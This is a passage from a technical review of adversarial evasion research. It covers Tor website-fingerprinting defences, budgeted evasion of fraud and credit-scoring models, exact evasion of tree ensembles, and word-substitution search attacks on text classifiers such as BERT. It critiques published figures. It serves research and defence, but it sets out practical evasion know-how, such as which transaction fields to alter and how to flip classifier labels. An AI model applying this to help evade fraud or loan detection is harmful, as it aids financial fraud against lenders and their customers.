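A user could not apply the method to live traffic. The search needs the whole trace to choose where to insert packets, and by the time the trace is complete, the eavesdropper has recorded it. Reusing insertions computed on an old visit does not work well, because two visits to the same website produce different traces. Shan and colleagues tested this with an earlier defence that also tailors its changes to each trace, and the changes computed for one visit protected another visit to the same site only 18% of the time. A cooperating computer in the Tor network would also have to send any inserted incoming packets.

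Shan and colleagues instead compute a pattern of dummy packets in advance, chosen to work on all of a user's sample visits to a given website. The software can then insert the pattern while the page loads. It also doesn't need the eavesdropper's classifier, because patterns computed against a surrogate classifier transfer well. They report at least 94% protection.

An eavesdropper can respond with adversarial training. *WFCAT* (2024) notes that defences based on adversarial changes need the entire trace and often fail against classifiers trained on those changes. Protection from a rival method using one precomputed pattern for all traffic dropped to 76% once the eavesdropper trained on it. Shan and colleagues therefore derive each pattern from a key that only the user holds, so the eavesdropper cannot generate the same patterns for training. Later defences have mostly moved in the same direction,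 and *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) describes a general shift from changes tailored to one trace and one model towards changes that need little advance knowledge of either.

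## Fraud and loan scoring: search with costs and gains

Fraudsters who spend money to evade a detector expect to make money from it. The bot experiment, which put prices on tweets and likes, measured only the cost of evasion. Kireev and colleagues also count the attacker's gain, and they base both an attack and a defence on the difference between gain and cost.

### Money as the limit

Unlike an altered picture, an altered row in a table of transactions doesn't have to look like the original. In a conference talk, Kireev and colleagues illustrated this with a $267 Visa payment that a detector flags until the recipient's email domain changes from epfl.ch to gmail.com. The bank receives only the altered version, so no one compares the two. Kireev and colleagues also don't require the altered row to keep its meaning. They consider it a threat if the fraudster can actually submit it and profit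 from it.

Their cost-bounded adversary has a budget ε and looks for any evasion x′ with C(x, x′) ≤ ε. Their utility-bounded adversary also considers the gain g(x′), the money that a successful evasion brings in. The utility of an evasion is

u(x′) = g(x′) − C(x, x′),

and this adversary wants an evasion with a utility of at least τ, the smallest profit worth the trouble. If edits leave the gain unchanged, the condition becomes C(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, which is a separate budget for each row. With τ at $50, a fraudster can spend up to $150 on a $200 transaction and $1,950 on a $2,000 one, and won't bother with a $40 one. Either adversary can succeed exactly when the minimal evasion cost M(x) is within the budget.

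The defender has to guess the adversary's costs, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that resists every adversary with those costs also resists any adversary with higher ones. The defender can account for the risk of getting caught by subtracting the expected loss from the adversary's gain.

### Buying the most score per dollar

In this edit graph, an edge joins two rows that differ in one feature, so a single edit can set a feature to any permitted value. Numeric features are limited to a grid of values. A coarse grid makes the search faster but can miss a cheaper evasion that lies between its points. Kireev and colleagues assume that costs add up across features and that edits don't change the gain.

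Their search, Universal Greedy, keeps one candidate at a time. From a row v it moves to the row t with the highest value of

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where f is the score for the class that the adversary wants and c(v, t) is the price of the edit. It buys the largest increase in score per dollar.

This rule can choose an edit that leaves too little money for the one that would succeed. Suppose the score is 0.35 and must exceed 0.5, and the adversary has $10. Edit A adds 0.20 for $10, or 0.02 per dollar. Edit B changes a different feature and adds 0.05 for $1, or 0.05 per dollar. The search chooses B, which raises the score to 0.40 and leaves $9, too little for A. A alone would have raised the score to 0.55. With a beam width of two, the search keeps A in its queue and returns to it when B doesn't lead to a score above 0.5.

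The greedy search had already queried A, because it needs A's score to compute the ratio. It discarded the evasion because the published procedure tests a candidate only after taking it off the queue. Testing every score as it arrives would fix this example without extra queries, but it wouldn't help if A needed a second edit to succeed.

### The price lists

| Dataset | Rows | Editable features | Gain | Prices |
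|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 3,400 accounts | 4 | number of followers | $0.025 for a like or retweet, $2 for a tweet or reply |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | about 600,000 transactions | 3 | transaction amount | $0.10 for device type, $0.20 for email domain, $20 for card type |
| Home Credit | about 300,000 loan applications | 28 of 33 | loan amount | from $0.10 for the weekday of the application to $1,000 for a fake diploma |

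The most elaborate price is for an external credit score. Some borrowers pay a person with good credit to share an account with them, which is called piggybacking. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves a score x halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from x to x′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)).

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, and going from 0.5 to 0.95 costs about $33,000. This cost model isn't fully realistic, since credit agencies don't publish their formulas, but the example shows that the method can handle prices that rise steeply.

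The targets were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. On IEEE-CIS their accuracies were 62%, 83% and 77%. The search found evasions for nearly every transaction that TabNet classified correctly, at an average profit of $125. Its success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, but that was also the least accurate model. On Home Credit the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the calculation treats the whole loan as profit.

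### Ranking rules and beam widths

Kireev and colleagues compared their rule with three others. "Basic greedy" divides the new score, rather than the increase, by the price. Potential search also accounts for the remaining budget. The rule labelled A* adds the classifier's confidence to the money spent so far. It lacks the guarantee of the A* search used on bots, because confidence is not a lower bound on a price in dollars and the queue held only one candidate. The table gives success rates on IEEE-CIS in per cent, averaged over the three models.

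| Ranking rule | Beam width | $10 | $30 | Transaction amount | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score increase per dollar | 1 | 45.32 | 56.57 | 56.22 | 68.20 |
| Score increase per dollar | 10 | 45.32 | 56.01 | 55.65 | 56.01 |
| Score increase per dollar | 100 | 45.32 | 56.53 | 56.18 | 56.53 |
| A* | 1 | 42.37 | 55.62 | 55.34 | 53.47 |
| Potential search | 1 | 45.32 | 55.14 | 56.18 | – |
| Basic greedy | 1 | 42.37 | 55.46 | 55.38 | 53.82 |

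With a limited budget, the choice of rule changes the success rate by less than three percentage points. The same is true on the Twitter data at every budget.

The success rates for the three beam widths agree to within a percentage point at the first three budgets, but with an unlimited budget the narrowest beam leads by almost 12 points. The paper's text says the rates agree to within a point, without mentioning this exception. The conference paper and the extended version print the same numbers, so the mismatch is not a typing error in just one of them.

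The 68.20% figure seems unreliable. All three edits together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget already allows every combination, and each search should get the same result with $30 as with an unlimited budget. Searches at widths 10 and 100 do, but at width one, all three rules with a figure in both columns get different results, and two do worse with the unlimited budget. The unlimited runs at width one probably used different transactions or settings from the rest. They are not evidence that a narrow beam beats a wide one, and the 15-point lead over A* in that column is equally doubtful.

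The other columns support only the conclusion that widening the beam gains nothing on a graph where no row is more than three edits from the start. They can't show whether the rule makes the mistake described above, because it can't occur at the tested budgets. A $10 budget covers both cheap edits but never the card, and a $30 budget covers everything. Buying the cheap edits first rules out the card only if the budget is at least $20 and below $20.30. Kireev and colleagues describe the Twitter results as equivalent but report no numbers for them. They also didn't test beam widths on Home Credit, where 28 editable features give a greedy search many more chances to go wrong.

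### Comparison with gradients and with the optimum

Kireev and colleagues compared greedy search with a gradient-based attack by adapting projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. PGD follows the gradient in small steps and moves the result back inside the budget after each one. Their version weighted the distances by price and converted the final numbers back into valid categories. PGD needs a differentiable model, which rules out XGBoost, and they ran the comparison only against TabNet. Greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost, whether PGD took 100 steps or 1,000. All three editable features in IEEE-CIS are categories, which suits a discrete search. The baseline was also their own adaptation, so the result may not hold against attacks designed for tables.

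Uniform-cost search gave the true minimal costs. Evasions found by greedy search cost an average of 1.03 times the minimum against TabNet and 1.80 times over all models, with a median of 1. A few cost more than 100 times the minimum, which at these prices can only happen when the search selects the $20 card although changing the device or the email domain alone would have been enough. The success rate doesn't reflect this mistake, but it matters when estimating how expensive evasion is.

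### Training against a budget

Adversarial training needs a fresh evasion for every row in every round, and the graph search takes thousands of queries to find one. Kireev and colleagues therefore train against an easier problem that PGD can handle. They represent each category by an indicator that is 1 for the current value and 0 for the others, and let the indicators take fractional values. The price of a change is

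(lowest price of changing the feature) × ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in its indicators).

If the lowest price is $2, a complete switch from one category to another changes two indicators by 1 each and costs ½ × 2 × $2 = $2, as it should. Half a switch costs $1, although no real row can contain one. The relaxed price never exceeds the real one, so the relaxed budget covers every change the real adversary can afford. The distance estimate for bots was admissible because it also never overestimated. The relaxed region is also convex, so PGD can quickly find the nearest point within the budget after each step.

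The drawback is that the model also learns to resist impossible rows, and this shows in its accuracy on IEEE-CIS.

| Training of TabNet on IEEE-CIS | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Budget of $1 | 73% |
| Budget of $3 | 72% |
| Budget of $10 | 69% |
| Budget of $30 | 66% |

A real fraudster with $1 has the same options as one with $10, since both can change the device and the email domain but neither can afford a new card. Yet training against the $10 budget lowers accuracy by four percentage points more than training against the $1 budget. In the relaxed problem, $10 pays for half a new card, or for changing the device type a hundred times over, because the formula sets no limit on the size of a change.

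Leaving out the three editable features gives 68.5% accuracy and makes evasion impossible within this edit set. Training for $30 gives lower accuracy and still allows some evasion. On the Twitter data, leaving out the editable features lowers accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so there is no reason to train a defence. This comparison is worth running first because it takes only one extra training run.

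On Home Credit, leaving out the editable features cuts accuracy from 68% to 55.6%, so adversarial training has more room to help. Training against adversaries with budgets up to $1,000 lowered accuracy by about one point, but it did little against an adversary who cares about profit, because someone who stands to gain hundreds of thousands of dollars will spend far more than $1,000. In some settings, the adversary's average profit even rose against the model trained for a $4,000 budget.

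Utility-bounded training instead gives each row the budget g(x) − τ, which concentrates the protection on valuable rows. With τ at $1 million, it cut the success rate by 40% and left accuracy at 68%. Lowering τ strengthened the protection but reduced accuracy to 61% at $600,000 and 57% at $300,000. These models also resisted adversaries with a fixed budget, though cost-bounded training did better when that budget was small. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know which kind of adversary to expect.

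The recommendation depends on assuming a constant gain. In the extended version, Kireev and colleagues also let the fraudster raise the transaction amount, at a cost of $1 for each dollar added. The attacks on undefended models worked about as well as before, and adversarially trained models still did better than undefended ones. But stricter training no longer reliably made models more robust, probably because the training still assumed a constant gain.

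### Exact answers for tree ensembles

This defence needs gradients, so it can't train XGBoost, which was the most accurate model on IEEE-CIS. Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed integer linear program finds the exact minimum evasion cost for tree ensembles.

The problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle with many clauses into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree returns 1 if its clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the total is positive only when every clause is true. A method that could efficiently evade any tree ensemble could therefore efficiently solve any such puzzle.

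The program often works in practice anyway. It has a variable p for each test in the trees, which is 1 if the test is true, and a variable l for each leaf, which is 1 if the row ends up there. Four kinds of conditions tie them together:

- Tests on the same feature must agree. An amount below $100 is also below $200, so p₁₀₀ ≤ p₂₀₀.
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- A leaf can be active only if the tests on its path have the right outcomes.
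- The values of the active leaves add up to a score on the other side of the threshold.

The solver then minimises the cost, which is a weighted sum of the p variables. If lowering a $250 transaction costs $1 for each dollar, the cost is 50p₂₀₀ + 100p₁₀₀, so getting below $200 costs $50 and getting below $100 costs $150.

Kireev and colleagues set this method aside because it measures cost by mathematical norms, but the program already accepts a different cost for each feature. The same construction works for any costs that add up across features, including the piggybacking formula, because the solver needs only the cost of reaching each interval between two thresholds. Categorical features require one more linear condition, that exactly one indicator is on for each feature. With only three editable features, uniform-cost search finds the exact minimum anyway. On Home Credit, the solver could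 have shown how far the costs found by greedy search against XGBoost exceed the minimum.

Exact results can show either weakness or robustness. On handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles the easiest to evade of the models they tried, including a neural network. They then added evasions to the training data in each round of boosting, more than 11 million in total, and got a much more robust model without losing accuracy. But a reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML pointed out that hardening a model against one measure of cost made evasion easier under others. Cost-bounded training on the Home Credit dataset had a similar weakness against attackers seeking profit.

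*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used the same kind of program on network intrusion detectors and got the opposite result. At the largest perturbation tested, random forests and XGBoost still detected more than 99% of attacks altered by two searches. Those searches changed one feature at a time, so they could have missed evasions that need several changes together. The exact program confirmed that the trees are robust within the tested limits.

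*Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) builds robustness into the tree itself by choosing each split to minimise the loss after an adversary has reacted to it. The paper reports that the resulting ensembles were accurate and almost insensitive to evasion on three datasets.

### Features that depend on each other

Kireev and colleagues say they avoided mutually dependent features, and they let the search change each feature independently. But their price list for Home Credit includes three yes-or-no features that depend on each other. These record whether the applicant's registered region differs from the region of residence, whether it differs from the region of work, and whether the regions of residence and work differ from each other. It is impossible for exactly one of them to be "yes", so a search that changes one for $100 can produce an application that a simple consistency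 check would reject.

Studies often ignore such rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 accounted for features that an adversary can't change and 38 enforced valid types and ranges. Only 13 did both and also respected relationships between features. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack on network data put invalid values as high as 247,739 into a categorical feature that codes the state of a connection. Versions of the attack that kept the categories valid took little extra time.

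Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of such rules changes the results. One of their four datasets comes from the lender Lending Club, where the monthly instalment has to match the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that raises the loan to $12,000 with the same rate and term must also raise the instalment to $398.57, or the row is invalid. Researchers ran a gradient attack on a neural network under four protocols and counted the valid rows that changed the model's decision.

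| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules during the attack | 3.7 | 0 |
| Same attack, then discard invalid rows | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair the row after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repair, and change only what the adversary controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

A tester who discards invalid rows at the end would wrongly conclude that the Lending Club model is almost impossible to evade, when in fact the attack produced few valid rows. A graph search can do the equivalent of repairing each step by defining an edit that changes the loan and the instalment together.

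Restricting the adversary raises the count on Lending Club because the count includes only valid rows. The 2,071.0 valid rows under the third protocol were 73.2% of those that changed the decision, so the total was about 2,829, nearly the same as under the fourth. The repair step corrected only the instalment, and the remaining invalid rows broke other rules. Freezing the features that borrowers don't control eliminated those violations, with little effect on how many rows changed the decision. On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction removed most of the successful attacks, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the model's reliance on features that a fraudster can't change.

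That low count seems to contradict the near-total success of Kireev and colleagues' search against TabNet on the same dataset, but the results probably differ because the two attacks allow different edits. In *FraudBench*, the attack can move each processed feature by at most 0.1. The indicator for the current category therefore never falls below 0.9, no other indicator rises above 0.1, and the repair step, which selects the largest, always restores the original category. This adversary can never switch to another type of card, whereas Kireev and colleagues' adversary can do so for $20. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit doesn't represent money. *CaFA* (2025) presents attacks on neural networks for tables that both account for costs and obey the constraints of a database.

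The protocol also affects which model appears most robust. Under an attack that needs only the model's scores, the neural network was the most robust of three models on IEEE-CIS when the rules were ignored, but XGBoost was the most robust after invalid rows were discarded. The second ranking mostly reflects performance on unaltered data rather than robustness, because discarding invalid rows brought the neural network back to within 0.003 of its result on unaltered data on all three datasets with rules.

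With repair and restricted features, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that ranks every fraud or default above every legitimate row scores 1. On Lending Club, the attack lowered the undefended model's score from 0.308 to 0.105, while the adversarially trained model scored 0.316 under attack. The gains from adversarial training were smaller on the other two datasets with rules, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. A simpler defence, clipping extreme values before they reach the model, never helped.

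## Sentiment and entailment classifiers: comparing search algorithms on text

Changing one word can be enough to evade a text classifier. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

Researchers have no exact test for whether an altered sentence keeps its meaning, unlike an altered loan application, which a program can check against the instalment formula. They rely on approximate similarity tests, and the strictness of those tests often affects the success rate more than the choice of search algorithm does.

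Most of the experiments use two tasks. A sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative. An entailment classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

### Substitute words and constraints

Morris and colleagues' library, TextAttack, builds each attack from four parts: a goal test, a set of edits, constraints that reject unsuitable texts, and a search method. In the edit graph, the edits are the edges, and the constraints remove nodes. Morris and colleagues point out that Kulynych and colleagues' graph-search library has no way to enforce such constraints on text.

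The usual edit replaces one word with another, and each word can change only once. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered texts. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that is about 6.7 × 10^20.

Substitutes come from several sources, each with faults. One source is word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* points out that a word's nearest neighbours therefore include opposites, such as "slow" for "fast". Many attacks use counter-fitted embeddings, which move synonyms closer together and push other related words apart. But each word still has only one vector, so a substitute may match the wrong sense of the word.

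Thesauri such as WordNet also mix up word senses, and they list few synonyms for many words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gets more substitutes from HowNet, a database that labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same labels as a sense of the other.

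A language model can also suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence, but these words may change its meaning. Yang, Liu and colleagues note in *BESA* (2021) that "like" and "hate" fit equally well between "I" and "this movie".

The constraints then filter the candidates. Most attacks require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. Many also set a minimum similarity between the two words' vectors, or between the original and altered texts. Two common measures for whole texts are BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder, both of which use neural networks to compare meanings.

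### What each search costs

If the 20-word text needs three substitutions to evade the classifier, greedy search uses 200 queries for the first, 190 for the second and 180 for the third, or 570 in total. Beam search with a width of eight uses up to 3,160. Both query counts grow with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more candidates in each round and can need more rounds.

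Word-importance ranking is much faster. It masks or deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, which takes 20 queries. It then works down the ranking, tries the ten substitutes for each word and keeps the best, so three substitutions bring the total to 50 queries. But the ranking stays fixed, even though one substitution can change how much the other words matter. A high-ranking word can also have no useful substitute. A variant called PWWS accounts for this by multiplying each word's importance by the effect of its best substitute, but it has to try all 200 substitutes first.

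Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, typically 60. In each round it selects pairs of texts, favouring those with better scores, and combines each pair into a new text by taking each word from one or the other. It then replaces a random word in the new text with the best available substitute. Twenty rounds take around 12,000 queries.

Particle swarm search also keeps 60 texts. Each one remembers the best version it has reached, and all of them know the best version found by any. Zang and colleagues give every word position a number, called its velocity, which sets the probability of copying the word from one of these best versions. Early rounds favour a text's own best version and later rounds favour the shared one. The search also makes random substitutions, which become rarer as more words change and stop once half have changed. If all 20 rounds run, the cost can reach the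 order of 240,000 queries. (The published velocity formula makes copying less likely where the words differ, which is the only place copying has any effect, so one of its signs is presumably a misprint.)

### The 2020 benchmark

New search methods often arrive together with new edit sets, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, the attack TextFooler filters its texts with a sentence encoder, but its developers compared it with a genetic search that used a different filter. *Searching for a Search Method* therefore runs the searches on identical edit sets. Its targets are BERT, a language model from 2018, and an older kind of neural network called an LSTM. Much larger models have since replaced both, so the success rates are history, but the comparison between searches is still informative. (Larger models can also lose accuracy on rewritten text, as the Gemma bot detector did.)

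The benchmark has three edit sets. The first uses counter-fitted embeddings and requires a similarity of at least 0.9 for both the word vectors and BERTScore. The second uses HowNet and keeps only the BERTScore requirement. The third uses WordNet and requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9. In all three, edits must preserve the part of speech. The table gives success rates on 1,000 Yelp reviews classified by BERT, with no limit on queries. The average number of queries per successful search is in brackets.

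| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Importance ranking by masking | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

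"Random word order" works like importance ranking but skips the ranking step. The averages leave out failed searches, so they don't show how much work it takes to test a whole set of reviews.

With embeddings, beam search with a width of eight succeeds on 3.2 percentage points more reviews than greedy search but takes about seven times as many queries. Particle swarm search succeeds on 7.7 points more than greedy search but takes 25 times as many queries. Widening the beam did not help in the fraud and bot experiments, where only three or four features could change, whereas a long review offers many more combinations.

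Importance ranking finds 84% as many evasions as greedy search with less than a quarter of the queries, but it changes the text more. On reviews for which every search found an evasion, it replaced 6.5% of the words, compared with 3.4% for greedy search and 3.2% for beam search with a width of eight. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, rose by 44% with importance ranking and by about 20% with the other two.

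Genetic search did poorly for the number of queries it used. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and edit set, it used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

The best choice also depends on the query budget. On reviews, importance ranking leads when queries are scarce, but greedy and beam search overtake it as the budget grows. On SNLI, a collection of short entailment examples, the ranking step can use more queries than it saves. With embeddings, greedy search needed seven queries per success on SNLI, while importance ranking needed 22. The benchmark paper recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones.

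### Credit for a looser edit set

Switching greedy search from embeddings to HowNet raises its success rate from 39.5% to 93.2%. This gain is three times the gap between the best and worst searches with embeddings. Random word order is the weakest search in every column of the table, yet with HowNet it succeeds on 72.3% of reviews in 279 queries, while particle swarm search with embeddings succeeds on 47.2% in 20,279. A paper that introduced random order and HowNet together could report 25 points more success with a seventieth of the queries, and readers might attribute the improvement to the search algorithm instead of HowNet.

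Even this benchmark doesn't show how much of the gain comes from HowNet's vocabulary. The HowNet edit set also drops the requirement for a minimum similarity between word vectors, because some of its words may have no vector. Having more candidates and removing this filter both raise the success rate, and no run measures the two effects separately.

Results for TextFooler suggest how much thresholds matter. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them and considers up to 50 neighbours for each in the counter-fitted embedding, with a minimum similarity of 0.7. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it succeeded on 79% of short film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. The success rate was 17% in the 2020 benchmark, which used the same dataset, ranking method and kind of embedding, but with a minimum similarity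 of 0.9 and the BERTScore filter. The samples and whole-text filters differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the constraints probably account for most of the gap.

### Whether simple heuristics are enough

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) argues that such constraints leave almost nothing to search. It reports that a word in the counter-fitted embedding has an average of only 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.9. Nearly three quarters of words have none, and the rest average 2.63.

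If those averages hold for a 20-word sentence, five or six of its words can be replaced, which gives about 1,200 altered versions. If every word had ten substitutes, there would be 6.7 × 10^20. The other constraints reduce the 1,200 further, so a tester could query every version and find out for certain whether any of them evades the classifier.

Berger and colleagues tested simple heuristics against BERT on short film reviews and SNLI. For each word, a heuristic picks one permitted substitute (the closest, the farthest or a random one) and keeps it if the score improves. The heuristics succeeded on 11% to 12% of the film reviews with about five queries, while greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35 queries.

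A fourth heuristic keeps drawing random substitutes until the label changes or it reaches a limit. It succeeded on 17.3% of the film reviews with 15 queries, close to the standard searches. When Berger and colleagues removed all constraints, it succeeded on 98.7% with 16 queries, while greedy search needed 1,112 queries to reach 100%.

The last comparison makes the heuristic look better than it is. The heuristic replaced 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. In an 18-word review, that is about seven words instead of fewer than two, and replacing seven may well change the meaning. This heuristic can also change the same word repeatedly, which the other searches are not allowed to do. All four heuristics query the classifier after each substitution and keep only improvements, so they are themselves searches that use few queries.

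The 2020 benchmark also covers edit sets that Berger and colleagues left out. The next table gives percentage success rates against BERT on the short film reviews. The last column comes from Berger and colleagues, who allowed the 50 nearest neighbours of each word without any constraint.

| Search | Embeddings, strict | WordNet | HowNet | Embeddings, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 99.6 |
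| Importance ranking by masking | 17.8 | 55.6 | 53.6 | 99.6 |
| Greedy | 20.6 | 59.4 | 78.6 | 100 |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 100 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 100 |

Berger and colleagues are right about the two outer columns, since the strict constraints leave little to find and almost any search works without constraints. Between these extremes, the choice of search algorithm matters a great deal. With HowNet, random order finds evasions for 49% of the reviews and particle swarm search for 82%. The choice also matters more for longer texts, as the two methods were 17 points apart on Yelp even with the strict embeddings. A fair comparison of search algorithms therefore needs an edit set that is neither nearly empty nor unlimited, which a tester can check by running random order first.

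### Replacing earlier choices

Liu and colleagues' local search can undo a substitution, which greedy search never does. In each round it considers every way to add a substitution, undo one or exchange one for another, and makes the change that improves the score most. It stops when no single change improves the score. Exchanging substitutions is enough to find the evasion that greedy search missed in the three-edit example.

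Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let f(S) be 1 minus the classifier's probability for the correct label after the substitutions S, and let C be the best possible set of substitutions. If at least one word has more than two substitutes, the result of the local search satisfies

2f(S) ≥ f(C) + correction.

When f is submodular, meaning that substitutions have diminishing returns, the correction is zero and the search achieves at least half of the best possible value. Otherwise, the correction can only lower the bound.

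This bound cannot guarantee an evasion. A classifier with two labels changes its decision only when f exceeds 0.5, but f(C) is at most 1, so half of it is at most 0.5. Liu and colleagues computed the bound for one review, got a value close to 0.5, and concluded that the search would almost surely succeed. The search did succeed, but their conclusion doesn't follow from the bound.

Submodularity is also rare here. Liu and colleagues found it in one of the 300 texts they tested. But *Searching for a Search Method* suggests that attacks on such models may be approximately submodular. Both can be true, because even a tiny violation is enough to fail the strict test. In Liu and colleagues' counterexample, one substitution raises the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths when made alone and by 4.8 millionths when made after another substitution. A violation of that size would hardly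 affect a greedy search.

The experiments are more informative about local search than the theorem is. Liu and colleagues replaced the search algorithm in five published attacks with local search and left the edit sets unchanged. Local search had a higher success rate than the original search in 25 of 26 settings. With TextFooler's substitutes, it raised the success rate against BERT on short film reviews from 79% to 93%, but it also raised the average number of queries from 128 to 614.

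Local search also needed fewer queries than the two population-based searches in all eight comparisons. Against BERT on SST-2, another set of short film reviews, local search and particle swarm search both succeeded 89% to 90% of the time, but local search used 344 queries and particle swarm search used 1,642. The paper claims an order-of-magnitude reduction in queries in six of the eight cases, but its tables show reductions of 3 to 23 times in those six, and only three are around tenfold or better. Against BERT on long IMDB film reviews, local search still took 4,332 queries, compared with 5,375 for particle swarm search.

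The evasions transferred less reliably to other models. When Liu and colleagues gave BERT the texts that had evaded an LSTM, BERT misclassified between 23% and 41% of them, depending on the dataset. BERT might have misclassified some of those texts anyway. Retraining on evasions gave limited protection, lowering the success rate of local search on IMDB reviews from 86% to 78%.

### Annealing as published

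BESA uses simulated annealing to choose which words to replace. It first generates substitutes with BERT and discards those with a different part of speech or a sentence similarity below 0.5. It then picks the best substitute for each word and ranks the words by their effect. Replacing the top three words can fail when replacing only the first and third would succeed, so the annealing searches over combinations of the ranked words. The search minimises the probability of the correct label plus 0.01 for each word changed.

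The published temperatures are too high for this design. They fall from 1,000 to 500 to 167, and then the search stops. The objective changes by at most about 1, and even at 167 the search accepts a worsening of that size with probability exp(−1/167), or 99.4%. The search therefore in effect picks at random from the top nine or so words, and none of its steps restores an original word.

BESA's reported results are nevertheless strong. On short film reviews classified by BERT, it succeeded 97.9% of the time and changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 92.4% and 11.9% for particle swarm search and 73.9% and 20.9% for TextFooler. But each attack used its own substitutes and recommended settings, so the comparison has the problem that the 2020 benchmark was designed to avoid. BAE, which also gets its substitutes from BERT, succeeded 83.2% of the time, but Yang and colleagues didn't give it the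 same filters as BESA.

If the code follows the published settings, the substitutes and the initial ranking probably account for most of the success. Eykholt and colleagues' experiment on domain names is better evidence about annealing because it gave annealing and a systematic beam search the same edits, and the beam search did better.

### Searching from labels alone

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses only the classifier's label, whereas all the searches so far need its score. Like the boundary attack, it starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, which it creates by replacing words at random until the label changes. This usually leaves far too many substitutions. TextHacker then repeatedly selects up to five of the changed words, restores the originals or tries other substitutes, and keeps the new text if the classifier still gets it wrong.

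These trials also show which words matter. If the text stays misclassified after a change at some position, TextHacker lowers that position's weight and becomes more likely to select it again. If the correct label returns, TextHacker raises the weight. The attack counts as a success if the final text differs from the original in less than 25% of its words.

With 2,000 queries per review, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against BERT using only the predicted labels. Particle swarm search succeeded on 60.3% and genetic search on 50.9%, even though both used scores. This doesn't show that labels are as useful as scores, because the two population-based searches are slow to start on long texts, and Yu and colleagues didn't include importance ranking, which needed at most a few hundred queries per success on Yelp in the 2020 benchmark. On entailment examples, which are much shorter,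 particle swarm search beat TextHacker by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points with a limit of 500 queries.

The learned weights reduce the number of words changed in the evasions but hardly raise the success rate. When Yu and colleagues replaced the weighted choice of substitutes with a rule that restores the original words, the success rate was still 81.0%, but the evasions changed 5.3% of the words instead of 3.4%. They also tried the attack on Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier. It succeeded on 15 of 20 reviews, and two earlier attacks that use only labels succeeded on 13 each, a difference too small to rank the attacks.

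### Whether readers agree with the original label

An altered review counts as an evasion only if its original label is still correct. Automatic filters can't confirm this, so Liu and colleagues asked three film fans to label altered SST-2 reviews as positive or negative and took the majority vote. The fans labeled 100 reviews from local search and 100 from particle swarm search, both of which attacked BERT using HowNet substitutes.

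| Reviews | Readers agree with the original label | Looks human-written (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 3.46 |
| Altered by particle swarm search | 79% | 2.64 |
| Altered by local search | 78% | 2.69 |

In the last column, 2 means "not sure". The readers found the altered reviews noticeably less natural, but on average still judged them slightly more likely to be written by a person than by a machine.

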